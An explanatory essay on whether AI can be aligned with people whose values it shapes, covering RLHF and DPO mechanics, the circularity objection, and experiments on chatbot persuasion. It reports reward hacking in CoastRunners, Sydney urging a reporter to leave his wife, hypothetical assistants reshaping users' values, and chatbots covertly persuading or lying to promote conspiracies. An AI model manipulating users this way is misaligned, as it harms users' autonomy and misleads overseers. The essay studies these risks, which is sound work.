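# The recursive alignment problem: can AI be aligned with people whose values and knowledge it shapes?

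## What does it mean to align an AI with human preferences?

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes AI alignment as the science of getting models to follow the requests, preferences and values of humans or of humanity. The worry behind it is older than the field. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who give a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021, *The Challenge of Value Alignment*).

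The recursive alignment problem arises because what people want can depend on the AI systems they use. Someone who talks to an AI system every day can pick up beliefs, tastes and ways of working from it, and those beliefs and tastes then help determine whether the next system counts as aligned. Some critics conclude that alignment is circular, or even incoherent. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what engineers align an AI system to, and how.

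### Six things an AI could match

An alignment target is whatever an AI system has to match. The common phrase "aligned with human preferences" conflates several targets, and *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, separates six. Different targets can require different actions, even for an ordinary request. Suppose a woman tells the assistant on her phone, "Wake me at six so I can run before work."

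| Target | The AI does | With the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what she tells it to do | rings at six |
| Expressed intentions | what she means it to do | rings at half past five, because her first meeting is earlier than usual and six would leave no time to run |
| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour shows she prefers | rings at half past seven, because she has switched off the last nine early alarms |
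| Informed preferences | what she would want if she were rational and informed | lets her sleep and suggests an evening run, because the pavements will be icy until ten |
| Interests | what is objectively best for her | lets her sleep, because she has been getting five hours a night |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that | buzzes her watch at six without a sound, because her flatmate has just come off a night shift |

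Gabriel finds a problem with every row. Instructions can be followed too literally. King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and an AI agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled endlessly, collecting points, and never finished the race. Matching intentions avoids this problem, but people can intend foolish or cruel things. Behaviour provides plenty of data, but many different sets of preferences would explain the same behaviour, and some of it reflects addiction. Informed preferences require a filter over the preferences people actually show, and a fully informed person could still want to harm themselves or others. Interests leave out morality, since stealing may be in someone's interest. Gabriel settles on values, but admits that this leaves open which values and who chooses them.

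One of these objections, which Gabriel draws from the economist Amartya Sen, is that preferences adapt to circumstances. People who have had few opportunities may come to want less, and to think that this is all they can hope for. An AI that serves people's existing preferences would serve these lowered ones too. The objection matters more here than it did in Gabriel's paper, because an AI system that people use all day is one of the circumstances that shape their preferences.

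An AI may still be able to influence the targets further down the table. Gabriel points out that in practice an AI would be aligned with people's beliefs about value, because nobody can give it value itself, and beliefs can change. Even interests, which look like the most objective target, are identified partly from evidence about what people think makes a life go well. The targets are not sharply separate in engineering terms either. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, notes that a reward function, the numerical score that an AI system learns to maximise, could encode any of Gabriel's six targets with minor changes.

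### What people judge with

People have to draw on their values, beliefs, concepts and skills to form preferences, such as for one answer over another, and to judge an AI system. We call these their cognitive resources.

Suppose a user asks an AI whether to fix her mortgage rate for five years, and gets two answers, one for fixing and one against. Which answer she prefers depends on her values, such as how much she minds risk. It also depends on where she thinks interest rates are going, whether she knows what an early-repayment charge is, and whether she can check the arithmetic. An AI could change her preference by convincing her that rates were about to rise, just as it could by making her more averse to risk, so knowledge belongs in the definition alongside values.

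*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes preferences as something people build from their reasons, values and beliefs. A change in what people believe therefore changes what they find useful, and a change in what they enjoy may change what they value for its own sake. People also change their values on purpose, for instance by practising an art to appreciate it better.

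People can use the same word for different concepts. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when a survey asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. But some respondents meant claims with sources by this, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted the AI to give unpopular views. Two of these people could each sincerely pick the more truthful of the same two answers and choose different ones.

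*Position: AI as Part of Self* (2026) argues that alignment research misses some of the most important failures when it treats the AI as something outside the person. These include the loss of skills and the transfer of epistemic authority, where people come to let the AI settle what is true.

### How training on human feedback works

The best-known way of getting human preferences into a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards answers that human raters prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. The paper gives far more detail than laboratories usually publish now, so the procedure makes a good worked example.

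Researchers at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, selected with a screening test. The contractors first wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This produced a decent starting model for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which came next.

For each request, a contractor ranked four to nine answers from the researchers' models. Ranking is an efficient way to collect pairwise comparisons, since one ranking of nine answers contains 36. The comparisons covered about 33,000 requests.

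**Fit a reward model.** A reward model is a second model, trained on the comparisons, that gives any answer a score. It uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $r(x, A)$ is the score of answer A to request $x$, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores the answer in favour of fixing the mortgage at 1.5 and the answer against it at 0.5. The gap is 1, and the formula predicts that raters will prefer the first answer 73% of the time. A gap of 2 would mean 88%, and a gap of 0 would mean 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks the first answer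 and 1.31 if the rater picks the second. If raters keep picking the second, training narrows the gap between the scores or reverses their order.

Only the difference between two scores affects which answer the model predicts people will choose. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would predict the same choices as any other pair one point apart, and Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. The score therefore has no meaning apart from the comparisons behind it.

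**Optimise the model against the scores.** The language model now answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process tends to find strange text that scores well and that nobody likes, because the reward model is only reliable near the kind of answers that people have compared. So the researchers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to request $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the same probability for the starting model, the quantity to maximise is the average of

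$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how much drift costs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still presents the method with this objective and the same rule for fitting the scores.

The best model under this objective gives each answer with a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model gave the two mortgage answers, which score one point apart, equally often. With $\beta$ at 1, the trained model gives the higher-scoring answer about 2.7 times as often as the other. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1, so users who get one of the two answers almost always see the higher-scoring one, even though only 73% of raters prefer it.

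Engineers can then repeat the comparing, fitting and optimising, with fresh comparisons of the newest model's answers.

The method worked very well by the raters' standards. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth as many parameters to GPT-3's. Contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT's answers at about the same rate.

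But Ouyang and colleagues write that the procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and not with human values in any broader sense. The contractors were not the users and had to guess what the person behind each request wanted. The company also shaped their judgments by writing detailed instructions and answering their questions in a shared chat room. The researchers asked them to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

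### Two variants, and what laboratories use now

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov and colleagues, removes the separate reward model. The exact form above ties each answer's score to how far the model has moved from its starting point, so engineers can put the model's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and train directly on the comparisons. This method optimizes the same objective as RLHF but doesn't use reinforcement learning.

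Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses written principles in place of much of the human comparison of answers. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), the model criticises and revises its own answers using those principles, and the criticisms become the training signal. This takes less human labour, but the result depends on the quality of the principles, which people still have to choose.

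Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale report that most providers still rely heavily on RLHF, that some use direct preference optimisation, and that providers disclose little about their methods. The laboratories' own documents confirm the lack of transparency. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, lists reinforcement learning data and human-preference data among the material used in later training, and Google (2026) repeats the list in its EU training summary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes training aimed at the values in "Claude's constitution", the company's statement of principles for its models. It adds that crowd workers help with "preference selection", but its account of training names no algorithm. OpenAI describes alignment improvements in GPT-6 Astra ranging from the composition of the initial training data to the grading of answers during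 reinforcement learning. Human comparisons remain in use at Google and Anthropic, but outsiders can only guess how much they count relative to written principles and automatic grading.

### The assumption that people stand still

The score $r(x, y)$ depends only on a request and an answer, not on when the answer is judged, who judges it, or which AI systems that person has been talking to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise criticize most alignment methods for assuming that the preferences they collect are static and independent of other people's preferences and of social norms. They accept that this is reasonable when an AI deals with people over short periods and its dealings can be separated from the wider social context. A contractor who ranks summaries for an afternoon probably has much the same standards at the end as at the start, but the standards of someone who consults an assistant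 for years may change.

Repeating the rounds does not remove the assumption. Suppose raters prefer the first mortgage answer 73% of the time this year and 50% of the time next year. The new reward model closes the gap between the scores from 1 to 0 and fits the new data perfectly well. It fits them equally well if the raters have learned something about mortgages, if they have tired of the first answer's style, or if a year of using an AI that advises against fixing has brought them round to its view. Direct preference optimisation works from the same comparisons and has the same blind spot. Written principles stay put on the page, but the people who revise them and judge the results do not. (Whether training also rewards an AI for producing such shifts is a separate matter, and so is whether some target other than preferences would escape them.)

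This creates a loop in which people train an AI, the AI changes people, and the changed people train and judge the next AI. Raters are only one way those people influence the next AI. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. It also trained the model on web pages that its crawler had gathered up to May 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, and some of the people who wrote them will have been using chatbots throughout that period. The training data also included output from earlier GPT models, so earlier models can influence later ones without first changing people.

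Other technologies change their users too. Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that no technology of any scale is value-neutral, because each makes some outcomes more likely and others harder to reach. AI training also feeds users' changed preferences back into the technology. Suppose an office worker lets an assistant draft her emails for two years and comes to like them brisk and cheerful, as the assistant writes them. When the next model arrives, she chooses its brisk, cheerful drafts over plainer ones. Her choice accurately reflects what she prefers, and the developer can count it as evidence that the new model is well aligned with her, even though the old model helped form that preference.

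## What exactly does the circularity objection claim?

According to the circularity objection, the office worker's liking for brisk, cheerful emails tells us little about whether her new assistant is any good, because the old one helped to produce it. People often put the objection loosely, which makes it hard to see what would count as an answer. In steps, it goes like this:

1. An AI system is aligned if it matches people's cognitive resources: their values, beliefs, concepts and skills.
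2. AI systems change the cognitive resources of the people who use them.
3. So an AI system helps to set the standard it has to meet.
4. A standard set by the thing it measures measures nothing.
5. So alignment is incoherent.

This is a reconstruction. Several critics defend some of the steps, but most of them stop before the last one.

### What each step needs

Premise 1 makes the standard depend on what people think. Someone who thinks an AI should serve people's objective interests, or principles settled by a fair procedure, can reject this premise, because changing what people think would not change either of those standards. Whether any such standard is really beyond the AI's influence is a dispute about premise 1.

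Premise 1 also leaves open when people's values should be measured. If an AI has to match what people valued before they ever used it, it can't change that standard by influencing them later, so step 3 doesn't follow. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that such a snapshot may misrepresent people's longer-term commitments. The argument therefore depends on whether a person's earlier or later preferences count.

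Premise 2 is a factual claim. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites experiments in which language models shifted people's views on policy and weakened their belief in conspiracy theories. The size and duration of such changes matter a good deal. Almost anything people use changes them a little, so an argument that needed only small changes would also apply to newspapers and cookbooks.

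Step 3 follows if "an AI system" means the same thing throughout, but it may not when a company trains each model once and then releases it. One model changed the office worker's taste, and a different model scored well because of it. A critic can reply that we should judge the company's whole line of models, or AI in general. The objection applies more directly to a personal assistant with a memory. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, point out that an agent with a record of past conversations can keep adjusting its model of the user. The same assistant could then shift someone's taste in March and adapt to the new taste in April.

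The objection depends mostly on premise 4. If a student writes the marking scheme for her own chemistry exam, her mark doesn't measure how much chemistry she knows. But if she writes only one question out of twenty and her teacher writes the rest, the mark still measures it fairly well. Step 3 establishes only that the AI *helps* to set the standard, while premise 4 is about a standard that the AI sets, so the argument needs a further step to connect them. A critic might argue that the AI's share grows over the years until little else is left, or that even a small share spoils the measure. The dispute over whether the loop makes alignment incoherent is largely about whether such a step can be justified.

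The step from premise 4 to the conclusion also needs an extra assumption. A bathroom scale that always reads 70 kilos measures nothing, but the people who step on it still have a weight. To conclude that alignment is incoherent, and not merely hard to measure, the critic has to assume that alignment is nothing more than the match, so there is nothing else to measure. Without that assumption, the argument supports a milder worry, that an AI might be aligned or misaligned and nobody could tell. That worry underlies the dispute about whether people can check an AI using judgement that the AI has shaped.

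People who call alignment circular may be making any of at least four separate objections, and answering one may not answer the others.

### There may be no fact about what people want

Suppose a man asks an assistant to plan his weekends for the year. If it starts him on climbing, he will love climbing by June. If it starts him on pottery, he will love pottery by June and have no interest in climbing. In January, the assistant tries to work out which plan fits what he will want in June. Either would, and nothing about him determines which activity he will want until the assistant picks one.

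Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls this kind of process "performative target shift", meaning that an AI system's behavior may influence the preferences and values that people later use to evaluate it. The name comes from performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict. For example, when a traffic app forecasts a clear road, drivers may take that road and fill it. Großmann's own example is that daily contact with AI systems might gradually make society more willing to accept AI agency.

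Target shift is one part of a wider case that alignment is not well defined. Großmann separates three problems: the normative problem of deciding what the target should be, the epistemic problem of finding out what people want and what an action will lead to, and the dynamic problem that the target changes. Values have always changed, as attitudes to gender and sexuality have over the past few decades, but with AI, the system being evaluated may cause some of the change.

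Großmann also argues against waiting for the results and calling an AI aligned if things turn out well. If nobody has fixed the intention beforehand, people can describe almost any bad outcome afterwards as unintended, and "misaligned" becomes a word for whatever went wrong. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. By the intentions and knowledge of the time, it might reasonably have counted as aligned. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, judging by results would make the same system misaligned in retrospect. He would rather assess alignment against a target fixed in advance, much as courts in negligence cases judge people by what they could have known when they acted. But people can move away from such a target, partly because of the AI, which makes alignment hard to test.

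Großmann discusses two replies. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling accept that people hold different values, and propose aligning AI with principles that a fair process produces. Großmann finds this more plausible than a single correct set of values, but says it moves the problem to defining a fair process. Gordon Dai and Yunze Xiao argue that developers can manage conflicting objectives together without resolving the conflict. Großmann agrees that this can produce useful systems, but says somebody still has to keep making choices about values.

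Even before an AI influences someone, it can be unclear what aligning with that person would mean. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as layered. The same person can have a short-term want (to stay on the sofa), a practical goal (to get fit), a commitment to being a certain kind of person, and more abstract values, all in conflict. It is unclear which layer an AI should follow.

*The self-unalignment problem*, a forum post by Jan Kulveit and a colleague, gives this inner conflict more weight. They argue that alignment is a relation between an AI and a person, so what it means depends on both. In their toy model, a person's parts have different goals but share a picture of the world, and some procedure turns what the parts want into action. "What she wants" could then mean the result of this procedure, what the individual parts want, or the result of a better procedure.

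These meanings can demand very different behaviour. Kulveit and his colleague imagine that you ask an assistant to find a nice place for a holiday with your partner. The assistant simulates years of your inner deliberation and works out that you stay with him only because you are afraid of living alone, and that on reflection you would want to break up. So it books somewhere horrible to provoke a fight. This might count as serving you very well if the standard is what you would want after enough reflection.

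In their other example, which really happened, Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his marriage. Most people took this as a plain case of misalignment, since the reporter presumably wanted to stay with his wife. But he also wanted a shocking and memorable story, and he got one. Kulveit and his colleague argue that without an explicit account of how an AI should handle people's inner conflicts, almost any behaviour counts as aligned under some definition. They do not conclude that Sydney was well aligned.

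Some arguments that the target of alignment is indeterminate do not involve AI influence. In *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, Vinding (2018) asks what our ancestors of ten million years ago would have wanted for the future of space colonisation. They could not conceive of it, so their preferences do not settle the question. Vinding thinks our own preferences settle about as little about alien states of consciousness. Showing that AI influence is harmless would not answer this objection.

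### An AI can match people by changing them

Kulveit and his colleague also imagine asking an assistant to help you be more productive at work. If you stopped caring about friends, family, sports and art, you would probably have more attention left for work, at least for a while. A smart AI may understand that this is not what you "really want" and still make you stop caring about them, because it is aligned with what you asked for. If it succeeds, you may not even complain, since you would no longer miss your friends much.

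Suppose an assistant acts on a picture of your values that is ten points away from your actual values. It could learn about you and move its picture nine points closer, or it could keep its picture and move your values nine points toward it. Either way, the gap shrinks to one point, and a test that compares the assistant with you at the end gives the same result. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran make this criticism of the usual definition of alignment. They argue that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, it cannot distinguish systems that respect human agency from systems that get compliance by shaping what people want.

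The circularity objection claims that alignment becomes too easy, since any AI with enough influence over what you want could achieve it, whatever its goals were at the start. This differs from the problem of the man planning his weekends, where nothing fixed the right answer. Here, what you want may be perfectly clear both before and after the AI influences you.

*The message hidden within the pattern*, a 2026 paper in *AI and Society*, calls its version of the objection the reverse alignment problem. Engineers can try to make machines fit the full complexity of human values, which is notoriously difficult, or human values can become simpler until machines can satisfy them. The paper argues that the second is already happening. It takes the mechanism, value capture, from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. A system reduces a rich value to a proxy that it can measure and maximise, the proxy spreads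 back into society, and people adopt it, often without noticing.

Suppose a woman goes running for the fresh air, the company and better sleep. She buys a watch that counts her steps. A year later she is walking round a car park alone at eleven at night because she is 400 steps short of her target. The watch now serves her goals almost perfectly, because they have become things it can count. The paper calls people in this position more "machine-like".

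The watch has no strategy for changing her, unlike the productivity assistant, which worked out that changing you would help. Reverse alignment can happen without an AI manipulating anyone, if people gradually settle for values that are easy to measure.

### People may lose an independent means of checking

A shopkeeper asks an AI assistant whether she has to register for sales tax. She checks the answer against what she knows about sales tax, most of which she learned from the same assistant last year. If it taught her the wrong registration threshold, she will approve an answer that repeats the mistake.

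In this case, she has lost a second opinion and may not know it. Nothing is indeterminate, because the law sets a threshold and she wants the right one, as she always has. The assistant has not altered her values to suit itself either.

She could look up the threshold on a government website, if she still has the habit of doing so and her search engine doesn't show her an AI summary first. Tomašev and colleagues write that AI-mediated interfaces are becoming the main way people get information. The more this happens, the more often sources that seem separate to a person will turn out to be the same source.

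Values can't be checked against an outside source such as a government website. Comparing the AI with a record of what people valued before it reached them may not work either. The forum post *AI models inherently alter "human values"* argues that any restatement of human values, by a person or an AI, necessarily reshapes them. In its example, a viewer likes archery and ukulele covers of game music. An ideal video service reads these interests straight from her brain, recommends videos to suit them, and ignores any new interests that its videos create. Three months later she has joined an archery club and is training for a tournament, and the ukulele covers have begun to grate on her. The service's record of her original interests is perfect, but it now leads to recommendations she doesn't want. If the service had kept updating the record, it would have been following interests it had helped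 create.

Research on how people form preferences gives some support to the claim about restatement. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although both figures carry the same information. They conclude that asking people for their preferences is itself an intervention. Even an honest attempt to record someone's values for later comparison may therefore change those values slightly.

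The post acknowledges that the argument is very broad. For example, a friend who recommends videos also changes what you like. The post singles out AI because institutions can use a model to speak for them and because people associate AI with science and technology, which gives one model far more influence over values than any friend has.

### The match may carry no moral authority

Suppose people at first dislike their AI assistants spending money without asking. The assistants ask before every purchase and include a box marked "don't ask again", and after two years most people find the question tiresome. In a careful survey, 80% of users then say they are happy for AI systems to make purchases on their own.

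A critic can argue that the 80% doesn't give developers permission to drop the safeguard, because the assistants themselves wore down the resistance. On this view, people's approval normally justifies what an AI does, but not when the AI produced that approval. The critic can make this objection while accepting that the survey has a definite, repeatable result and that the users may be right that the question wastes their time.

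Philosophers have long debated similar arguments, which infer how much a value counts from where it came from. Evolutionary debunking arguments challenge the authority of our values by pointing to their evolutionary origins. We may care more for our relatives than for strangers because ancestors who did so left more descendants, and that seems a poor reason to think that relatives really matter more. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine what such arguments mean for aligning AI. A critic who says that AI-shaped values lack authority is also making a debunking argument, with AI systems in the place of natural selection. The critic may have a stronger case because, unlike natural selection, the company that makes the assistant has a commercial motive.

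If every outside influence took authority away from a person's values, nobody's values would have any. Parents and teachers shape what children care about, and we usually think better of them for it. Kanwal and Tran point out that societies also deliberately shape adults' values, for instance through public health campaigns against smoking, and that bioethicists distinguish a patient's autonomous preferences from those produced by coercion or illness. So a critic who makes the complaint about lost authority has to explain which kinds of influence take it away. The complaint about lost means of checking doesn't require this explanation, because the shopkeeper's check fails even if the assistant taught her in good faith.

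### What the critics conclude, and what they call it

Few of these writers go as far as step 5. Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and calls alignment an important form of risk control. He disputes that anyone could solve it once and for all. Kanwal and Tran want to reform alignment. They think it is implausible to prevent AI systems from influencing preferences, and propose limits on how they do it. Kulveit and his colleague consider people's inner conflicts a central but neglected part of the alignment problem, which is a reason to work on them.

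The philosopher Herman Cappelen comes closest to the strong conclusion, at least in the title of his talk, *The Dangers and (potential) Incoherence of AI Alignment*. But in the abstract he argues from moral disagreement, which he thinks runs too deep for any universal set of core values to exist. The abstract does not mention AI changing what people value.

The argument has no agreed name either. "Recursive alignment problem" is not a standard term and has no clear origin. The software developer Kenneth Reitz uses similar wording in an essay about a "recursive loop", in which programmers put their values into code and the code shapes the minds of its users. "Recursive alignment" is also the name of an unrelated proposal to have AI systems align themselves with the process of resolving conflicts between goals. "Reverse alignment" has a second meaning too. At RadicalxChange's 2026 discussion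 event *Reverse Alignment*, it meant preparing institutions, economies and democracies to receive AI.

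## How far does AI change what people believe and value?

The second premise of the circularity objection is that AI systems change the cognitive resources of the people who use them. Experiments can test this premise more directly than the others. Tomašev and colleagues cite three experiments for it, but only the one on conspiracy theories tested whether the change outlasted the session, and none was designed to measure moral values. Other experiments fill some of these gaps.

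### How much moral judgements shift without AI

People also change their answers when no AI is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight listed features, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they stood to gain and how much they used to drink. The study had five sessions of 60 choices each, up to three days apart. The results come from 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

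Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the details reshuffled so that people would not recognise them. On average, people changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

Some of this is probably noise, but Keswani and colleagues also found signs of real change. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and models of the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. The steadier participants came to rely more on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they really thought or just got tired, and we can't tell which from their choices alone.

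Models trained to predict participants' choices also had an error rate 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. Errors for the least steady group mostly grew with time since training. An AI can therefore become worse at predicting someone's moral judgements within two weeks, even if it hasn't influenced them.

Influence here means the difference between how a person changes and how they would have changed if the AI had done nothing. Someone who revises one answer in five after talking to a chatbot might have done so anyway, so a good experiment needs a comparison group. It also has to look for movement in the direction the AI was pushing, because random revisions mostly cancel out across a group.

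### Opinions

A writing assistant can shift people's opinions without addressing them directly. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue their text. The participants didn't know that the researchers had set the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

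In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effect size, *d*, which divides the gap between two groups by the typical spread of individual answers, was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

Few participants noticed the slant. Of those whose view the assistant contradicted, 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10% of those whose view it supported. New arguments probably do not explain the whole effect, because participants' posts favored the assistant's position from the first sentence. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer what they think from what they find themselves writing.

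A larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found the same kind of shift in two experiments with 2,582 people. Science News, in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, reports that the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Particle.news, in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions*, reports that attitudes moved by about half a point on a five-point scale. It adds that they shifted even when people did not accept the suggested text, and that warning people about bias made little difference.

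Chatbots that argue openly also move opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. A conversation with GPT-4o moved them 2.9 percentage points (41%) further than a written message from an AI did, which implies a total shift of about 10 points. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on behaviour, measured, for example, by whether people donated a bonus.

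Chatbots are less persuasive when people think they are biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of misconceptions about economics when they had been led to see it as politically biased.

It is hard to tell from such results whether anyone's values have changed. If a chatbot persuades someone to support a higher minimum wage, they may have come to care more about low-paid workers, or they may only have come to believe that the policy would eliminate fewer jobs than they had thought.

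### Factual beliefs

The best-known experiment on beliefs comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). More than 2,000 Americans described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to change their minds, while the others talked to an AI about something unrelated. The conversations lasted about eight minutes.

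On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the first group than in the comparison group, and by 12.3 points more in a second study. In the first study, belief had not risen significantly ten days or two months later. Participants had also become slightly less likely to believe conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered.

*Science*, which published the paper, later attached an expression of concern. The researchers had screened participants inconsistently, and some of the published values were difficult to reproduce, as Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 people in the main analyses. The average fall in belief is still about 20%, and it still lasts two months. (The point figures above come from the original analysis.)

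Related experiments support the result. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, reduced belief in election fraud among 1,802 Republicans. A separate team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), reduced conspiracy beliefs about health in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the method works even on people who think they are talking to a human.

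Most people would call this kind of influence an improvement, but chatbots can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. The researchers told the AI to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It moved average belief substantially in both directions.

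The people the AI argued into a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative and collaborative than did the people it argued out of one, and they reported more trust in AI. A developer who relied on those ratings would have preferred the model that misled its users.

A later correction undid the damage. Telling the model to use only accurate information also made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. Even if newer models argue better, they won't necessarily mislead people more, because much depends on what their developers allow.

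Changes in belief can also affect how people feel about a group. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes a study in which conversations with a chatbot about facts durably weakened belief in these theories and left people more favourable towards Jews.

### Perception and stereotypes

An AI can also pass on a slant without arguing for anything. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) showed this in experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 people saw each group of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether it was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

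Glickman and Sharot then trained an image classifier on those answers, and its output was "more sad" 65% of the time. They attribute this to noise in people's answers. When a classifier cannot predict individual answers well, it can still be right slightly more often by favouring the more common one, which can turn a small bias in the training data into a large one in the model.

New participants then did the task with the classifier. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and could then change theirs. When working alone, they had called half the groups sad. With the classifier, the share they called sad in their first answers, before seeing the classifier's, averaged 56% and reached 61% by the end. People who saw other humans' answers instead showed no significant drift.

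This is a small version of the loop in which people train an AI and the AI changes people, although nobody trained a second classifier on the changed answers. The classifier's answers and its reputation both influenced people, who picked up less of its slant when the researchers passed it off as a human participant.

The face task had correct answers, so the researchers could tell that people's judgement had become worse. AI influence can also improve judgement. In another task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, again measured in answers they gave before seeing the algorithm's.

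The last experiment used Stable Diffusion, a commercial-style product that makes images from written descriptions and was not designed to persuade. When asked for photographs of financial managers, it produced white men 85% of the time. After participants looked at these images, the rate at which they picked a white man as the probable financial manager from a row of six faces rose from 32% to 38%. Among participants who looked at abstract patterns instead, it fell from 28% to 27%.

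### Tastes and moral values

There is much less evidence about tastes. Jakesch and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that biased writing assistants may affect what people write in restaurant and film reviews, but someone can write a kinder review without having enjoyed the meal more. Tomašev and colleagues cite studies in which recommender systems amplified users' preferences. None of the experiments described here tested whether people come to like an assistant's style after long use, so the office worker's taste for brisk, cheerful emails is plausible but still a guess.

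*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of moral judgement, a small study of 53 young people recruited through the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, including a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

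The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if the rating was below 5. The average rating of the acts that people had judged harshly fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation, and was 6.8 about two weeks later. The average for the acts they had judged mildly rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 about two weeks later, though only 26 people contributed to that comparison. For the acts they had discussed with the neutral chatbot, the average was 5.6 before the conversation, 5.5 after it and 5.4 about two weeks later. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and equally convincing.

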